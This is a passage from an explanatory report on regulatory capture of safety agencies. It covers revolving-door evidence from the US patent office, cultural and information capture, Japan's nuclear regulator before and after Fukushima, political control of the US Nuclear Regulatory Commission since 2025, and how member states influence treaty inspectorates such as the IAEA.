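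This is the most direct evidence of its kind about an institution that guards against catastrophe. The plants that the agency monitored less also complied worse, which counts against the innocent explanation that it had learned which plants were well run and left them alone. But companies choose how much to donate, and heavy donors may differ from the rest in other ways. Some of the 63 plants also shared an owner, so there are fewer than 63 independent cases. The study is better evidence that donations and lax monitoring went together than that the donations caused the lax monitoring.

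Critics of the federal mine safety agency point to a pattern in which enforcement is lax until an accident, strict for a while, then lax again, which looks to them like capture. In a later study, which Wallach reviews, Gordon and Hafer argue instead that the agency was following the changing preferences of elected governments, some of which wanted to go easier on business. They call this "conditional forbearance". If they are right, appointing more upright inspectors would not prevent the next accident, because the leniency comes from the voters' choice of government.

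Other evidence suggests that companies spend money where regulators are weakest. *Corporate Political Strategy in Contested Regulatory Environments* examined what American electric utilities gave to state politicians from 1999 to 2010. Utilities gave more when they faced more organized opposition in regulatory hearings, and the increase was larger when the regulators were inexperienced or close to reappointment. This shows what the companies hoped to achieve, but it doesn't establish whether they succeeded. *Power Play*, another study of utilities, notes that sceptics doubt firms get anything for their contributions.

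Making an agency independent of politicians reduces some of this pressure. Faure-Grimaud and Martimort (2003) showed in a formal model that independence makes policy more stable when governments with different aims succeed one another, but also makes it harder for the government in power to deter capture by the industry.

### Jobs for former officials

Suspicion that the prospect of industry jobs influences regulators is much easier to find than proof. In 2007 the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, complained about an NRC commissioner who had left to join Shaw, a large nuclear construction company. Its article *Former NRC Commissioner Moves Through Revolving Door* notes that the NRC had eased its oversight of some construction work and that few companies stood to gain more from this than Shaw. The commissioner had also led a task force that proposed faster approval of new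 plants, but the NRC did not approve several of the proposals that most favoured the industry. Nobody can tell from one commissioner and a handful of decisions how that person would have voted without the prospect of a job.

The US patent office is a much better place to look for an effect because it makes thousands of comparable decisions every year. Its examiners decide whether inventors get a patent and how much it covers. Law firms prepare most applications and like to hire former examiners. An examiner typically earns between $75,000 and $104,000 after two years, while a patent attorney can start at up to $160,000. Supervisors have to approve junior examiners' decisions but seldom look closely.

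Tabakovic and Wollmann's *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018, revised 2024) linked just over a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. The patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each specialist group, so examiners could not pick the strongest applications from a firm they wanted to join.

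Examiners granted patents to their future employers 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more often than to other firms, a relative increase of 12.6 to 17.6 percent. The lowest estimate comes from the strictest method, which compares how the same examiner treated different firms and adjusts for some firms filing better applications. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 14 percentage points, which excludes zero but leaves the size of the effect uncertain.

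There is an obvious alternative explanation. An examiner might come to admire a firm because it submits good work, and therefore both approve its applications and apply for a job there. Tabakovic and Wollmann tested this in several ways:

- They looked at other firms in the same postal district as the one that eventually hired the examiner, since an examiner who wants to work in Chicago has reason to please several Chicago firms. In the strictest comparison, these firms also had a grant rate 5 percentage points higher.
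- They compared years with different amounts of hiring. The advantage for future employers averaged 7.4 percentage points when private job growth was weak and 16 when it was strong.
- They used the location of each examiner's old college, because people often look for work near where they studied. Examiners who later left for law firms granted more patents to firms near their college, while examiners who stayed at the office showed no such pattern.

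Admiration for good work does not easily explain these results, least of all the effect of the job market. The patents also show signs of lower standards. Patents that examiners granted to future employers received 19 to 24 percent fewer citations from later patents, a common measure of quality (21 to 27 percent if the model's logarithmic coefficients are read directly as percentages). The examiners also demanded less narrowing of the claims. Examination normally adds about 65 words of qualifying language to a patent's shortest independent claim, but it added 11.5 to 13.9 fewer when the applicant's law firm later hired the examiner.

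Tabakovic and Wollmann do not conclude that examiners and firms made explicit deals. A social norm, or an examiner's wish not to annoy a possible future employer, would produce the same data. Either explanation fits De Chiara and Schwarz's theory well but makes Carpenter and Moss's third condition hard to meet, because a firm can benefit from an examiner's hope of a job without doing anything improper.

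The size of the effect in a safety agency is uncertain. A bad patent rarely ruins the examiner who granted it, while an inspector who overlooks a dangerous fault may face a public inquiry. Patent examiners also make decisions largely alone. But a nuclear engineer who leaves the regulator has far fewer possible employers than a patent examiner, and so may be more careful not to offend them.

### When the prospect of a job improves the work

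A firm may also hire a former official because they were good at the job. Ambitious officials then have a reason to work hard and learn their subject, and perhaps to be strict, since a tough former regulator is useful to a firm.

Several studies of finance support this view. Tabakovic and Wollmann review them in *Effects of Regulatory Capture* (2017), an earlier version of their paper. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found that more bank regulators left for private employers in periods of intense enforcement. If firms mainly rewarded leniency, one would expect fewer to leave in those periods. Agarwal and colleagues found that state bank supervisors were more lenient than federal ones, but that differences in staff turnover between states did not explain how lenient each state's supervisors were.

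DeHaan and colleagues studied lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets. De Chiara and Schwarz report that lawyers who pursued cases more aggressively, for example by winning higher damages or seeking criminal proceedings, were somewhat more likely to join law firms later, though the link was weak. Lawyers who went on to work in Washington tended to be more lenient. In Brazil, Barbosa and Straub found that health officials who later joined private suppliers had paid less for products than their colleagues. Hiring officials from suppliers looked harmful, because those officials bought more from their former employers and paid more.

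The two effects can exist in the same person. Elisabeth Kempf found that the more accurate credit analysts at the rating agency Moody's were more likely to get jobs at the investment banks whose securities they rated, but also that analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers. Tabakovic and Wollmann found that patent examiners who later joined law firms granted patents that received about 6 to 9 percent more citations than patents their colleagues granted, but lowered their standards for firms that might hire them.

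Whether ambition makes an official stricter or more lenient probably depends on who can see the work. When a government lawyer wins a large penalty, every law firm in the field hears about it, so strictness shows potential employers the lawyer's skill. A patent examiner's leniency is visible mainly to the firm that benefits. Much of a safety inspector's work is closer to the examiner's, because a fault found early attracts little notice outside the plant and the agency. The plant's owner may value the inspector's skill at finding faults, because the owner has more to lose from an accident than anyone else in the industry. But the owner also remembers which inspectors insisted on expensive repairs that proved unnecessary.

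## Capture through shared outlook: Japan's nuclear regulator and others

An official who takes no bribes and wants no job in the industry can still come to share its outlook. Engstrom (2013) calls this the "creeping colonization of ideas" and contrasts it with the older theory of capture, which is based on the organizing power of small groups.

### How regulators come to think like an industry

The law professor James Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, asked why American bank regulators spent two decades loosening rules before the crisis of 2007 to 2009. Some wanted jobs in banking, but many sincerely believed that free financial markets would make credit cheaper for everyone. Many people disagreed at the time. When the main regulator of national banks proposed in 2003 to exempt them from more state laws, it received over 2,700 letters. Most of the letters that people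 had written themselves opposed the plan, but the agency kept the central part of it.

Kwak's explanation is cultural capture, in which an industry gets what it wants because its regulators share its outlook, without anyone having to state that outlook or pay for it. He describes three channels through which this happens.

The first is identity. People trust members of their own group more, even when the group was formed at random. In one experiment, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted and dealt more honestly with trainees from their own randomly assigned platoon than with those from other platoons. Bank regulators often worked inside the banks they supervised. In 2010, an employee of a bank's existing regulator told one of the bank's executives, "No, I'm one of you," after the executive mistook the employee for a member of the new consumer protection bureau.

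The second is status. Experimenters labelled some players "stars", supposedly for their trivia quiz scores but in fact more or less at random, and other players then offered the stars more money. Bankers had wealth and glamour, and Nobel laureates supported their theories. An official who could not follow the mathematics of a new risk model had to choose between a crude old rule and a theory that famous economists endorsed.

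The third is relationships. Regulators care about the opinion of people they will meet again. Similarly, supermarket cashiers worked faster when a productive colleague could watch them from behind, but only if the two often shared shifts. Most of the people regulators will meet again come from industry. In early 2011 the chairman of the US futures regulator estimated that large institutions and corporations accounted for more than 90 percent of its 475 recent meetings on new financial rules.

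These experiments are good evidence that the pressures exist, but they involve small stakes and simple choices, so they don't show how much such pressures can change a regulation. Kwak concedes that usually nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided the outcome, because people always have several reasons for a belief. He also points out that human nature did not change in the 1990s, so the three channels cannot by themselves explain the timing of deregulation. He suggests that they mattered more as finance became harder to understand and bankers' pay rose further above officials' salaries.

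If he is right, cultural capture is harder to undo than bribery. An official who has adopted a firm's view as part of a professional identity cannot be won over with a better offer, as a bribed official could, and may not respond to argument either.

Kwak expects the effect to be strongest where regulators resemble the people they regulate and mix with them socially, where the industry has prestige and a public purpose, and where the questions are technical. Nuclear power fits this description well. Its engineers and inspectors often have the same training, and many in both groups believe they are giving the public clean and secure energy.

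The economist Willem Buiter, whom Kwak quotes, used the term "cognitive regulatory capture" for much the same thing. He thought officials at the US Federal Reserve had absorbed Wall Street's aims and its picture of reality "as if by osmosis". One of his examples was an emergency interest rate cut of 0.75 percentage points in January 2008, after share prices had fallen. But an official with no sympathy for Wall Street might also have cut rates, because falling share prices can be a sign of a weakening economy, and the United States had entered a recession the month before.

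### Flooding the agency

An industry can also gain control of a decision by supplying more material than anyone can check. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, calls this information capture and blames American administrative law for it. The law requires an agency writing a rule to consider everything people submit, but it doesn't require them to keep their submissions short or clear. Firms with money therefore have good reason to submit as much as they can. Agency staff fall behind, and public interest groups drop out because they can't afford the experts to read it all, which leaves hardly anyone to challenge the industry's submissions.

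This can happen even when officials are determined to resist the industry, and even when no firm intends to overwhelm them. Wagner therefore doubts that simple fixes will work once the flood has started.

*Rulemaking in the Shade* examined the rules on toxic air pollution that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set for more than 100 industries. Before publishing a proposed rule, the agency had an average of 84 informal contacts with industry and 0.7 with public interest groups. Industry then submitted about 81 percent of the formal comments and public interest groups 4 percent. The changes the agency made after the comment period favoured industry by four to one.

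Industry sent about twenty times as many comments as public interest groups but won only four times as many changes, so the groups did better per comment. Some of industry's contacts were also necessary, because factory owners know their equipment best. The 84 early contacts are more worrying, because they came before outsiders had a proposal to read. Kwak cites the EPA as an agency whose staff tend to identify with the environment, so a strong sense of mission evidently does not prevent the imbalance.

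### Japan's regulator before Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Three reactors melted down and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. The main safety regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power. A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, issued guidelines and was supposed to double-check NISA's work.

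The National Diet, Japan's parliament, appointed a commission of ten outside experts to investigate. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) draws on more than 900 hours of hearings and interviews with 1,167 people. When NISA ignored several requests for documents, the commission had to ask the Diet to compel their release. The evidence is unusually rich for a regulator, but the witnesses spoke after the disaster and many had reputations to protect.

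The commission found that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. They also knew that a wave higher than the Japan Society of Civil Engineers had estimated could disable the seawater pumps and damage a reactor core. NISA knew that TEPCO had prepared no defence against this but gave the company no specific instructions. NISA did not publish or record its evaluations, so outsiders could not challenge them.

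TEPCO also postponed work on earthquake safety. The oldest reactors were designed for ground acceleration of 265 gal, about 27 percent of gravity. After new guidelines came out in 2006, NISA told operators to check their plants against them. TEPCO raised its assumption to 600 gal and sent in interim reports. The first covered a reactor building and only seven of the many important pieces of equipment, but NISA accepted it. The full check was due in June 2009, but TEPCO privately moved the deadline to January 2016. When the earthquake struck, the company had not reinforced any of the three reactors that later melted down.

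The National Diet of Japan's commission also described how the industry shaped the rules themselves:

- NISA told operators that they did not need to plan for a complete loss of power because it was unlikely and other safeguards existed. It then asked the operators to write the justification.
- NISA adopted the civil engineers' method for estimating tsunami heights without checking it, although the power companies had improperly taken part in choosing it.
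- From the early 1990s, regulators let operators decide for themselves how to prepare for severe accidents. When the regulators began to move towards binding rules in 2010, the companies lobbied through their national federation to slow them down.

According to the commission, TEPCO opposed new rules because they could interrupt reactor operations and help opponents who might sue. The case comes closer than most to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture, because the commission identified specific safety measures that the industry had deliberately delayed.

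But NISA also had its own reasons to be lenient. It had assured the public for years that the plants were safe, so a demanding new rule would have implied that they had not been safe enough. The government had wanted more nuclear power since the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the commission found that TEPCO obeyed METI and relied on it. NISA may therefore have been lenient partly because it was following national policy, as Carrigan argued about the American offshore drilling agency.

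### Other explanations, and the problem of hindsight

Lukner and Sakaki (2013) compared the Diet's inquiry with three others in *Lessons From Fukushima*. The cabinet's inquiry criticised the regulators less harshly and mainly found that they lacked staff, technical knowledge and authority over the companies. A private inquiry stressed a decades-old "safety myth" that a serious accident could not happen in Japan. It also noted that the utilities had far more money and expertise than the agencies, whose career paths favoured generalists. TEPCO's own inquiry maintained that nobody could have anticipated such a large tsunami, but the company later repudiated much of this defence.

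The weakness that the cabinet's inquiry described is compatible with capture. The Diet's commission thought that NISA's lack of expertise had led to capture. The private inquiry wanted to end the practice of moving officials every two or three years. In theory, frequent moves make corrupt bargains between individuals harder to sustain, but in Japan they also left officials with too little knowledge to question what TEPCO told them.

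In his preface to the Diet commission's report, its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan" and traced it to national habits such as reflexive obedience and reluctance to question authority. He thought other Japanese in the same posts might well have done the same. The political scientist Gerald Curtis objected in the *Financial Times* that if culture explains what people did, nobody has to take responsibility for it.

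The commission's formal conclusions fit the evidence better than the preface does. In its conclusions, the commission blames organizations and rules, which a government can change. Japan's national character can't explain why American bank regulators deferred to their industry in similar ways. Kwak uses "culture" much more narrowly, to mean the assumptions that a particular agency shares with a particular industry.

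Hindsight affects all of these accounts. Kwak warns that a bad outcome does not prove a policy was bad, because a reasonable gamble can fail. Suppose a regulator has 100 warnings on file, each about an event with a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening in any given year. On average, one of those events will happen within ten years. Investigators will then find the warning about it and may never look at the other 99. Before 2011, TEPCO argued that a large tsunami was improbable and that the methods for calculating the odds were unreliable. The Diet's commission thought the company had skewed its calculations, but an official in 2008 would have had to judge those calculations without knowing that a large tsunami was coming.

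This objection does not apply to some of the evidence against NISA. The agency had ordered the earthquake checks itself, and by the end of 2009 it could see that TEPCO had not finished them. NISA was also wrong to let companies write the justification for their own exemption, whether or not an accident followed. These failures are better evidence of capture than the tsunami warnings, but weaker evidence of what caused the meltdowns, because the other three inquiries attributed the critical damage to the tsunami and only the Diet's commission seriously considered that the earthquake might have caused it.

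### Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio is a useful comparison because its regulator, the NRC, was formally independent and had no duty to promote nuclear power. After other plants found cracks in the tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel, NRC staff wanted Davis-Besse to check for them by the end of 2001. The owner wanted to wait for its planned refuelling stop the following spring. Senior NRC officials held back a shutdown order, and the NRC and the owner compromised on mid-February.

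In December 2002, the NRC's inspector general criticized the officials' wish to spare the company money. He also found that the agency seemed to want absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant, although its own standard required reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected the criticism and defended his staff's judgment that the reactor could safely run until February.

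Both men may have been partly right. Officials can sincerely put safety first and still have adopted the owner's view of how much evidence justifies a shutdown. Kwak's theory would predict this kind of shift in the burden of proof, which can happen without any payment or promise. But hindsight makes the officials look worse here too. They were weighing the risk of cracked tubes and did not know about the hole in the lid, where only a thin stainless-steel lining still held in the reactor's coolant.

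### The successor

Japan replaced NISA in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, a commission that is legally independent of ministers. Asia Pacific Initiative's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, the follow-up to the private inquiry, describes the main changes. The authority's staff now come under the environment ministry instead of METI. Officials who transfer to it are supposed to stay, so they have less reason to please a ministry that promotes nuclear power. The government also abolished the Nuclear Safety Commission, which ended a confusing division of responsibility but also meant losing a second opinion.

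These reforms address two of Kwak's channels by weakening officials' identification with, and ties to, the promoters of nuclear power. They do less about the companies' greater expertise.

The new authority has shown that it can refuse the industry. In 2020 two reactors at the Sendai plant had to shut down because their owner missed a deadline to build facilities for surviving a terrorist attack. In 2024 the authority turned down a restart for the first time, because it could not rule out an active fault under the Tsuruga 2 reactor.

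Since then the government has pushed harder for nuclear power. A law that took full effect in June 2025 lets METI decide how long reactors may operate, and allows some to run for more than 60 years after their start by not counting certain idle periods. The authority still has to approve the safety of ageing reactors. In July 2026 the government set its first numerical targets since the accident for replacing old reactors, up to five by the 2040s and as many as 14 by the 2050s, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026). A new energy package that followed on 26 August calls for the maximum use of nuclear power, with safety as a prerequisite, according to Ohno's *Japan Unveils New Energy Policy Package* (2026).

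On the same day, the authority announced that it would relax the deadline for building anti-terrorism facilities, the rule that had stopped the Sendai reactors. Operators will still have five years to build them, but the period will begin when a reactor starts operating instead of when the authority approves the construction plan. The Thai news service RYT9 (2026) reported that this would spare the Onagawa 2 reactor a shutdown expected in December 2026. The reactor restarted in late 2024, so its owner gains about three years to finish the work.

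The timing does not prove that the government pressured the authority. The new rule can also be defended, since a reactor that has not started up is a less dangerous target. But the authority changed the rule just as a plant was about to break it, and it had not done the same for Sendai. Unlike NISA, which had let TEPCO move its earthquake deadline privately, the authority acted in public, where critics can challenge the decision.

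The authority also still depends on the companies for much of its information. In 2026 the president and chairperson of Chubu Electric, Japan's third-largest utility, announced their resignations after the company had manipulated earthquake data for two reactors over several years (Japan Today, *Chubu Electric Power execs resign over falsified quake safety data*). After an investigation by outside lawyers, the company withdrew its applications to restart the reactors (Japan Today, *Chubu Electric withdraws applications for Hamaoka nuclear reactors restart*). A regulator needs enough experts of its own to check or repeat the companies' measurements, because moving it to another ministry does not protect it against false data.

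## Political control of a national regulator: the US nuclear commission since 2025

The United States separated nuclear regulation from promotion in 1975, and Japan moved its regulator away from the ministry that promotes nuclear power after Fukushima. Since 2025, however, the US president has brought the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) closer to the White House and to the Department of Energy (DOE), which promotes nuclear technology.

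An elected government has several ways to redirect a safety agency without repealing its law. It can dismiss the agency's leaders, which warns those who stay. It can review draft rules before the public sees them and hold back any it dislikes. It can set deadlines that limit how much the staff can check. It can give part of the safety review to another department, leaving the regulator less to decide. If enough staff leave, the agency can look into fewer problems at once, whatever its rules require.

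### A new mission statement

Congress made the first change, with support from both parties. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 required the NRC to license reactors more efficiently and to update its mission statement. The new statement, which the commission published in January 2025, says that the agency enables the safe use of nuclear technology for the benefit of society. David Wright, a Republican commissioner, worked closely on it with Bradley Crowell, a Democrat.

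All five commissioners discussed the results at a hearing in May 2026 (Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, *The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Proposed Fiscal Year 2027 Budget*, 2026). The chairman, Ho Nieh, explained the "enabling" approach with an example from his earlier time at the agency. Staff reviewing a reactor design had taken a great interest in a ventilation system that had no safety function, and their managers told them to stop because it would not affect the outcome. This approach saves time if managers correctly judge which issues could affect the outcome.

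Congress changed the agency's purpose openly and by a vote, so this was not mission drift. But "enabling" is vague, and the next president had firm views about what it should mean.

### Executive Order 14300

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. It gives the commission at most 18 months to decide whether a company may build and operate a new reactor of any type. An Oklahoma state agency's summary, *Executive Order 14300*, also lists a one-year limit for deciding whether an existing reactor may keep running, and an instruction to cut staff.

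The order enforces the deadlines by capping how much the NRC can recover in the hourly fees it charges companies for reviewing their applications. For example, if the cap covered 20,000 hours of work and the staff found a problem that would take another 5,000 hours to resolve, the agency would have to pay for those hours from other funds or stop working on the problem.

The order also required the NRC to rewrite its regulations. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) set an 18-month limit for this too, and called for the agency to balance safety against nuclear energy's economic and national security benefits.

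Finally, the order moved some of the NRC's authority to other departments. If DOE or the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) had already tested a design, the NRC was to examine only the new risks of using it commercially. A department that promotes reactors would then decide part of their safety case.

### Removing commissioners

Three weeks later, on 13 June 2025, Trump fired Commissioner Chris Hanson, a Democrat, by email. Camacho (2026), in *How the NRC lost its independence*, reports that Hanson had spoken out against cuts to the federal workforce. Hanson called the firing illegal because the NRC's statute lets a president remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the White House had alleged none of these.

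Annie Caputo, a Republican who had long wanted the NRC to relax standards she thought excessive, announced her resignation in July, citing family reasons. But three people told Camacho about an earlier White House meeting at which the president's personnel director had made clear to her that the energy secretary was in charge. Two people said she had hinted that she felt passed over for the chair, and was leaving either in protest or before Trump could fire her. These accounts are anonymous and leave her motives unclear.

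Her departure left two Democrats and one Republican on the commission until December. The overhaul continued anyway, so the president did not need a Republican majority to redirect the agency. Crowell told the senators that one reason was that commissioners now had to think twice before speaking "for fear of being fired," and he thought this affected the staff too.

A year after Hanson's firing, the Supreme Court gave legal support to such dismissals. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6–3 on 29 June 2026, the Court held that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from dismissal. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision on which Congress had relied when it created dozens of independent agencies. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so officials who use that power must answer to the president,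 who answers to the voters. He added that officials whom the president cannot control often end up serving Congress instead.

The ruling covers only the FTC, and the court left open whether some other bodies might be exceptions. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* describes similar removal protections at other agencies as legally precarious. The NRC makes and enforces binding rules, as the FTC does, so its commissioners have probably lost their protection. The court upheld the protection of Federal Reserve governors in a separate case that day.

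In her dissent, Justice Sotomayor named the NRC among the agencies likely to come under the president's control. She warned that firings could also defeat the other safeguards in such laws. A president could dismiss every member of the other party despite a rule reserving seats for both, and could cut short the long terms meant to provide continuity. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the majority but shared some of this concern. He thought Congress might never have given the agencies such broad powers had it known that presidents would control them. Congress could now need enough votes to override a veto to take those powers back.

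### White House review of draft rules

In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to send their significant rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews regulations. Executive departments had done this for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now publishes a draft rule only after it and OIRA agree on the text. The agency told Camacho that if they cannot agree, the president decides.

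Nieh said that OIRA's comments had mostly concerned the stated need for a rule and its costs and benefits, and had generally changed little of the technical substance. Outsiders can't easily check this because the negotiations take place before publication. The commissioners have also stopped making their individual votes on these rules public. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, the committee's senior Democrat, asked for a list of all votes since the executive order, and Nieh agreed to supply it.

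Review can also delay changes that a government wants. The commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion machines in May 2025. The draft went to the White House in July and was still there the following February.

### A new chair and a new organization

Trump made Nieh chairman on 8 January 2026. Nieh had worked at the NRC before, and later for a company that runs reactors. The appointment was an ordinary use of power, since the president has always chosen the chair from among the commissioners. Both parties had supported Nieh's confirmation. With Hanson and Caputo gone and two new members seated, Republicans now had a three-to-two majority.

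In February 2026 the agency reorganized. According to Senator Shelley Moore Capito, the committee's Republican chair, the new structure matches staff to the expected work and removes layers of management. At Commissioner Matthew Marzano's suggestion, the commission told the staff to write a plan for managing the change.

A three-person steering committee now manages the rewriting of the rules, a less visible change that may have mattered more. No commissioner attends its meetings. Camacho identifies the members as the NRC's top career manager, the NRC's general counsel and a senior legal adviser from DOE. The general counsel had just come from DOE, where he was briefly acting general counsel.

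Whitehouse called the committee a "covert commission within a commission" and asked to whom it reported. Nieh did not name anyone. He replied that it was a temporary group that coordinated the project, that it did not write the rules, and that commissioners could still reject its recommendations. Commissioners do have that formal power, but a committee that sets priorities and shapes each proposal has a lot of influence over what they vote on.

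The commission also changed how it oversees operating reactors. Senator Edward Markey said that inspection hours would fall by nearly half. He objected most to the NRC's plan to stop running mock attacks that test whether guards can defend a plant. The NRC would end its exercises by the end of 2027, and plant owners would design and conduct their own. Markey had written a 2005 law requiring the commission to conduct the exercises free of conflicts of interest, and he compared the plan to letting students grade their own exams. Marzano also saw a conflict of interest but thought the agency might find a way to manage it.

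The proposed budget for 2027 would cut funding for the NRC's inspector general by 24 percent. An earlier inspector general investigated why NRC officials had delayed the shutdown of Davis-Besse.

### The rules and licences that followed

By May 2026 the NRC had given TerraPower the first permit in over 40 years to build a commercial reactor cooled by something other than ordinary water. The review took less than 18 months and finished nine months ahead of schedule. The agency had also licensed a fuel factory, renewed the licences of 15 operating reactors, and completed one renewal in under a year, its fastest ever.

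The NRC's progress is only partly due to the executive order. The agency also finished Part 53, a set of licensing rules that fit any type of reactor, but Congress had asked for those in 2019. Whitehouse quoted TerraPower's chief executive as saying that progress at the regulator had begun four or five years earlier. Crowell warned that the agency was meeting its targets while reviewing roughly one new application at a time, and would struggle when several different designs arrived together.

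Most of the rewriting came later. In July 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reported a 553-page proposal to change how the agency licenses reactors. The NRC has also proposed narrower environmental reviews and changes to its radiation protection rule. Nieh said in September that final rules would keep appearing well into 2027 (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). The president's order set an 18-month deadline that expired on 23 November 2026, so the NRC would miss it for much of the work.

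The first major change to reactor rules under the order became final on 22 October, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). It lets companies use evidence from DOE and military test reactors when they apply for a commercial licence. The NRC's treatment of those reactors had already caused a public dispute. Wright told senators in 2025 that the DOE adviser on the steering committee had expected the NRC to "sort of rubber-stamp" reactors that the other departments approved, and said he had refused. Another person familiar with the meeting said the adviser had only proposed that the agencies review designs at the same time.

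The final rule is milder than the order. Under it, a company can use an earlier authorization as one way to show that a design is safe, but it must still explain how the evidence meets the NRC's requirements and address any differences in the design or site. How much this protects the public will depend on how closely the NRC's staff examine the other departments' data.

Two more final rules followed within three weeks. One, which Newsroom America dates to 30 October, speeds up hearings for people who contest a licence, so that most cases should take about a year and the simplest about six months. The other concerns the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts that Congress set up to advise on reactor hazards. The committee will now concentrate on new kinds of reactor and other issues important to safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory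 Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Its chairman supported the change, which will save time on familiar designs but give outside experts fewer chances to notice a problem that the staff had classed as routine.

### Who left

The NRC had about 2,800 employees at the start of 2025. Crowell told the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works that 510 had left in the previous 16 months and only 59 had joined. The agency lost about 18 percent of its staff and replaced roughly one in nine of those who left.

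About 8 percent of the staff leave in a typical year, which would have meant around 300 departures over the same period, so people left at about 1.7 times the normal rate. Hiring so few people did at least as much damage, because even ordinary turnover would then have shrunk the agency quickly.

Crowell said that those who left included senior executives and specialists, "the very senior, most experienced folks." The agency fired its top career manager, and its general counsel resigned. By February 2026, about a third of those who had left had taken the administration's government-wide buyouts, according to Camacho. The rest had resigned or been fired.

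Staff also left for reasons other than politics. Nieh mentioned long commutes, the wish to work from home and better pay in private companies. Whitehouse, a critic of the administration, attributed the losses partly to the NRC's own success, since a reviving industry wanted to hire its experts. Another commissioner saw the departures as a chance for younger employees to take on more responsibility.

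In May the NRC was trying to hire about 80 people and expected 30 interns. Interns are still not fully qualified when their programme ends after about 18 months, so they cannot soon make up for decades of lost experience. *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, called on the NRC to improve how it assesses its workforce needs.

### Correction or interference?

The administration says that it is correcting an agency that gave too little weight to the benefits of nuclear power. The White House's *Executive Order 14300* (2025) opens by stating that between 1954 and 1978 the country authorized 133 reactors that were later completed. Many in the industry agree that licensing had become too slow and expensive, as did the members of both parties who voted for the ADVANCE Act. On this view, voters should be able to choose how much caution they want, and they cannot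 do so if nobody can overrule the commission. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Republicans made the same argument for the *Slaughter* ruling.

Critics accept that elected officials may set policy but object when they supervise the regulator's work. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC under President Obama, told Camacho that an agency is not independent when the White House or other agencies tell it how to do its business. Three serving officials, speaking anonymously, said the NRC now makes major decisions only with the consent of DOE or the White House. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, concluded that the orders had compromised the agency's political independence. Nieh rejected this when Murphy raised it. He said the commission follows the administration's general policies but makes its own regulatory decisions, and would take longer than 18 months over a licence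 if safety required it.

The two sides disagree most about whether general policy can be separated from particular safety decisions. There is strong evidence that the White House and DOE have shaped the NRC's priorities, staffing and rules, but no public evidence that either has dictated the outcome of a particular safety review. Two DOE officials denied that the administration's representative at the agency had told commissioners how to vote. But officials who could lose their jobs over an unwelcome decision may do what the administration wants without being told, and because the votes are secret, outsiders would have trouble detecting this.

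Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a longtime critic of the industry, called the overhaul an experiment to test whether regulation had held nuclear power back. He blames cheap natural gas and a lack of finance instead. The overhaul's effects on licensing speed will show up within months and on construction within a few years, but a moderate loss of safety might not show up for decades.

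Supporters of nuclear power also have reason to worry about these precedents, because a later president who opposed it could fire commissioners, hold up rules at the White House and let experienced reviewers leave. Reactors take years to license and build and then run for decades, so their owners need a regulator whose standards stay stable from one administration to the next.

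## How member states politicize treaty inspectorates

A treaty inspectorate answers to many governments, including the ones it inspects, whereas a national regulator such as the NRC answers to one government, and the companies it inspects have no vote on its findings. Member states fund the inspectorate, elect its head, vote on its reports, supply some of its information and decide whether to admit its inspectors. They can politicize its work by using any of these powers for their own ends.

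Governments have kept these powers deliberately. In the 1990s they negotiated the Additional Protocol, which helps the IAEA look for undeclared nuclear activities. In *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure* (Gevorgyan, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former senior official at the agency, says that many states refused some of the powers it wanted because those powers would have infringed national sovereignty.

The IAEA's main protection is that its Secretariat assesses what a state has done but leaves the verdict to the Board of Governors.

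### Money and the choice of leader

The United States pays about 25 percent of the IAEA's regular budget and also makes large voluntary contributions, while Russia and China pay much less. Rauf thinks this inevitably affects how the agency behaves.

The United States openly used its financial leverage over the IAEA in 1982. A year after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, the IAEA's General Conference, the annual meeting of all its members, rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials. The United States walked out and suspended its payments, returning in 1983 only after the Director General confirmed that Israel was still a full member. Because the dispute was over an ally's seat, it is evidence that a large contributor has leverage over the agency, but not that money changes inspection reports.

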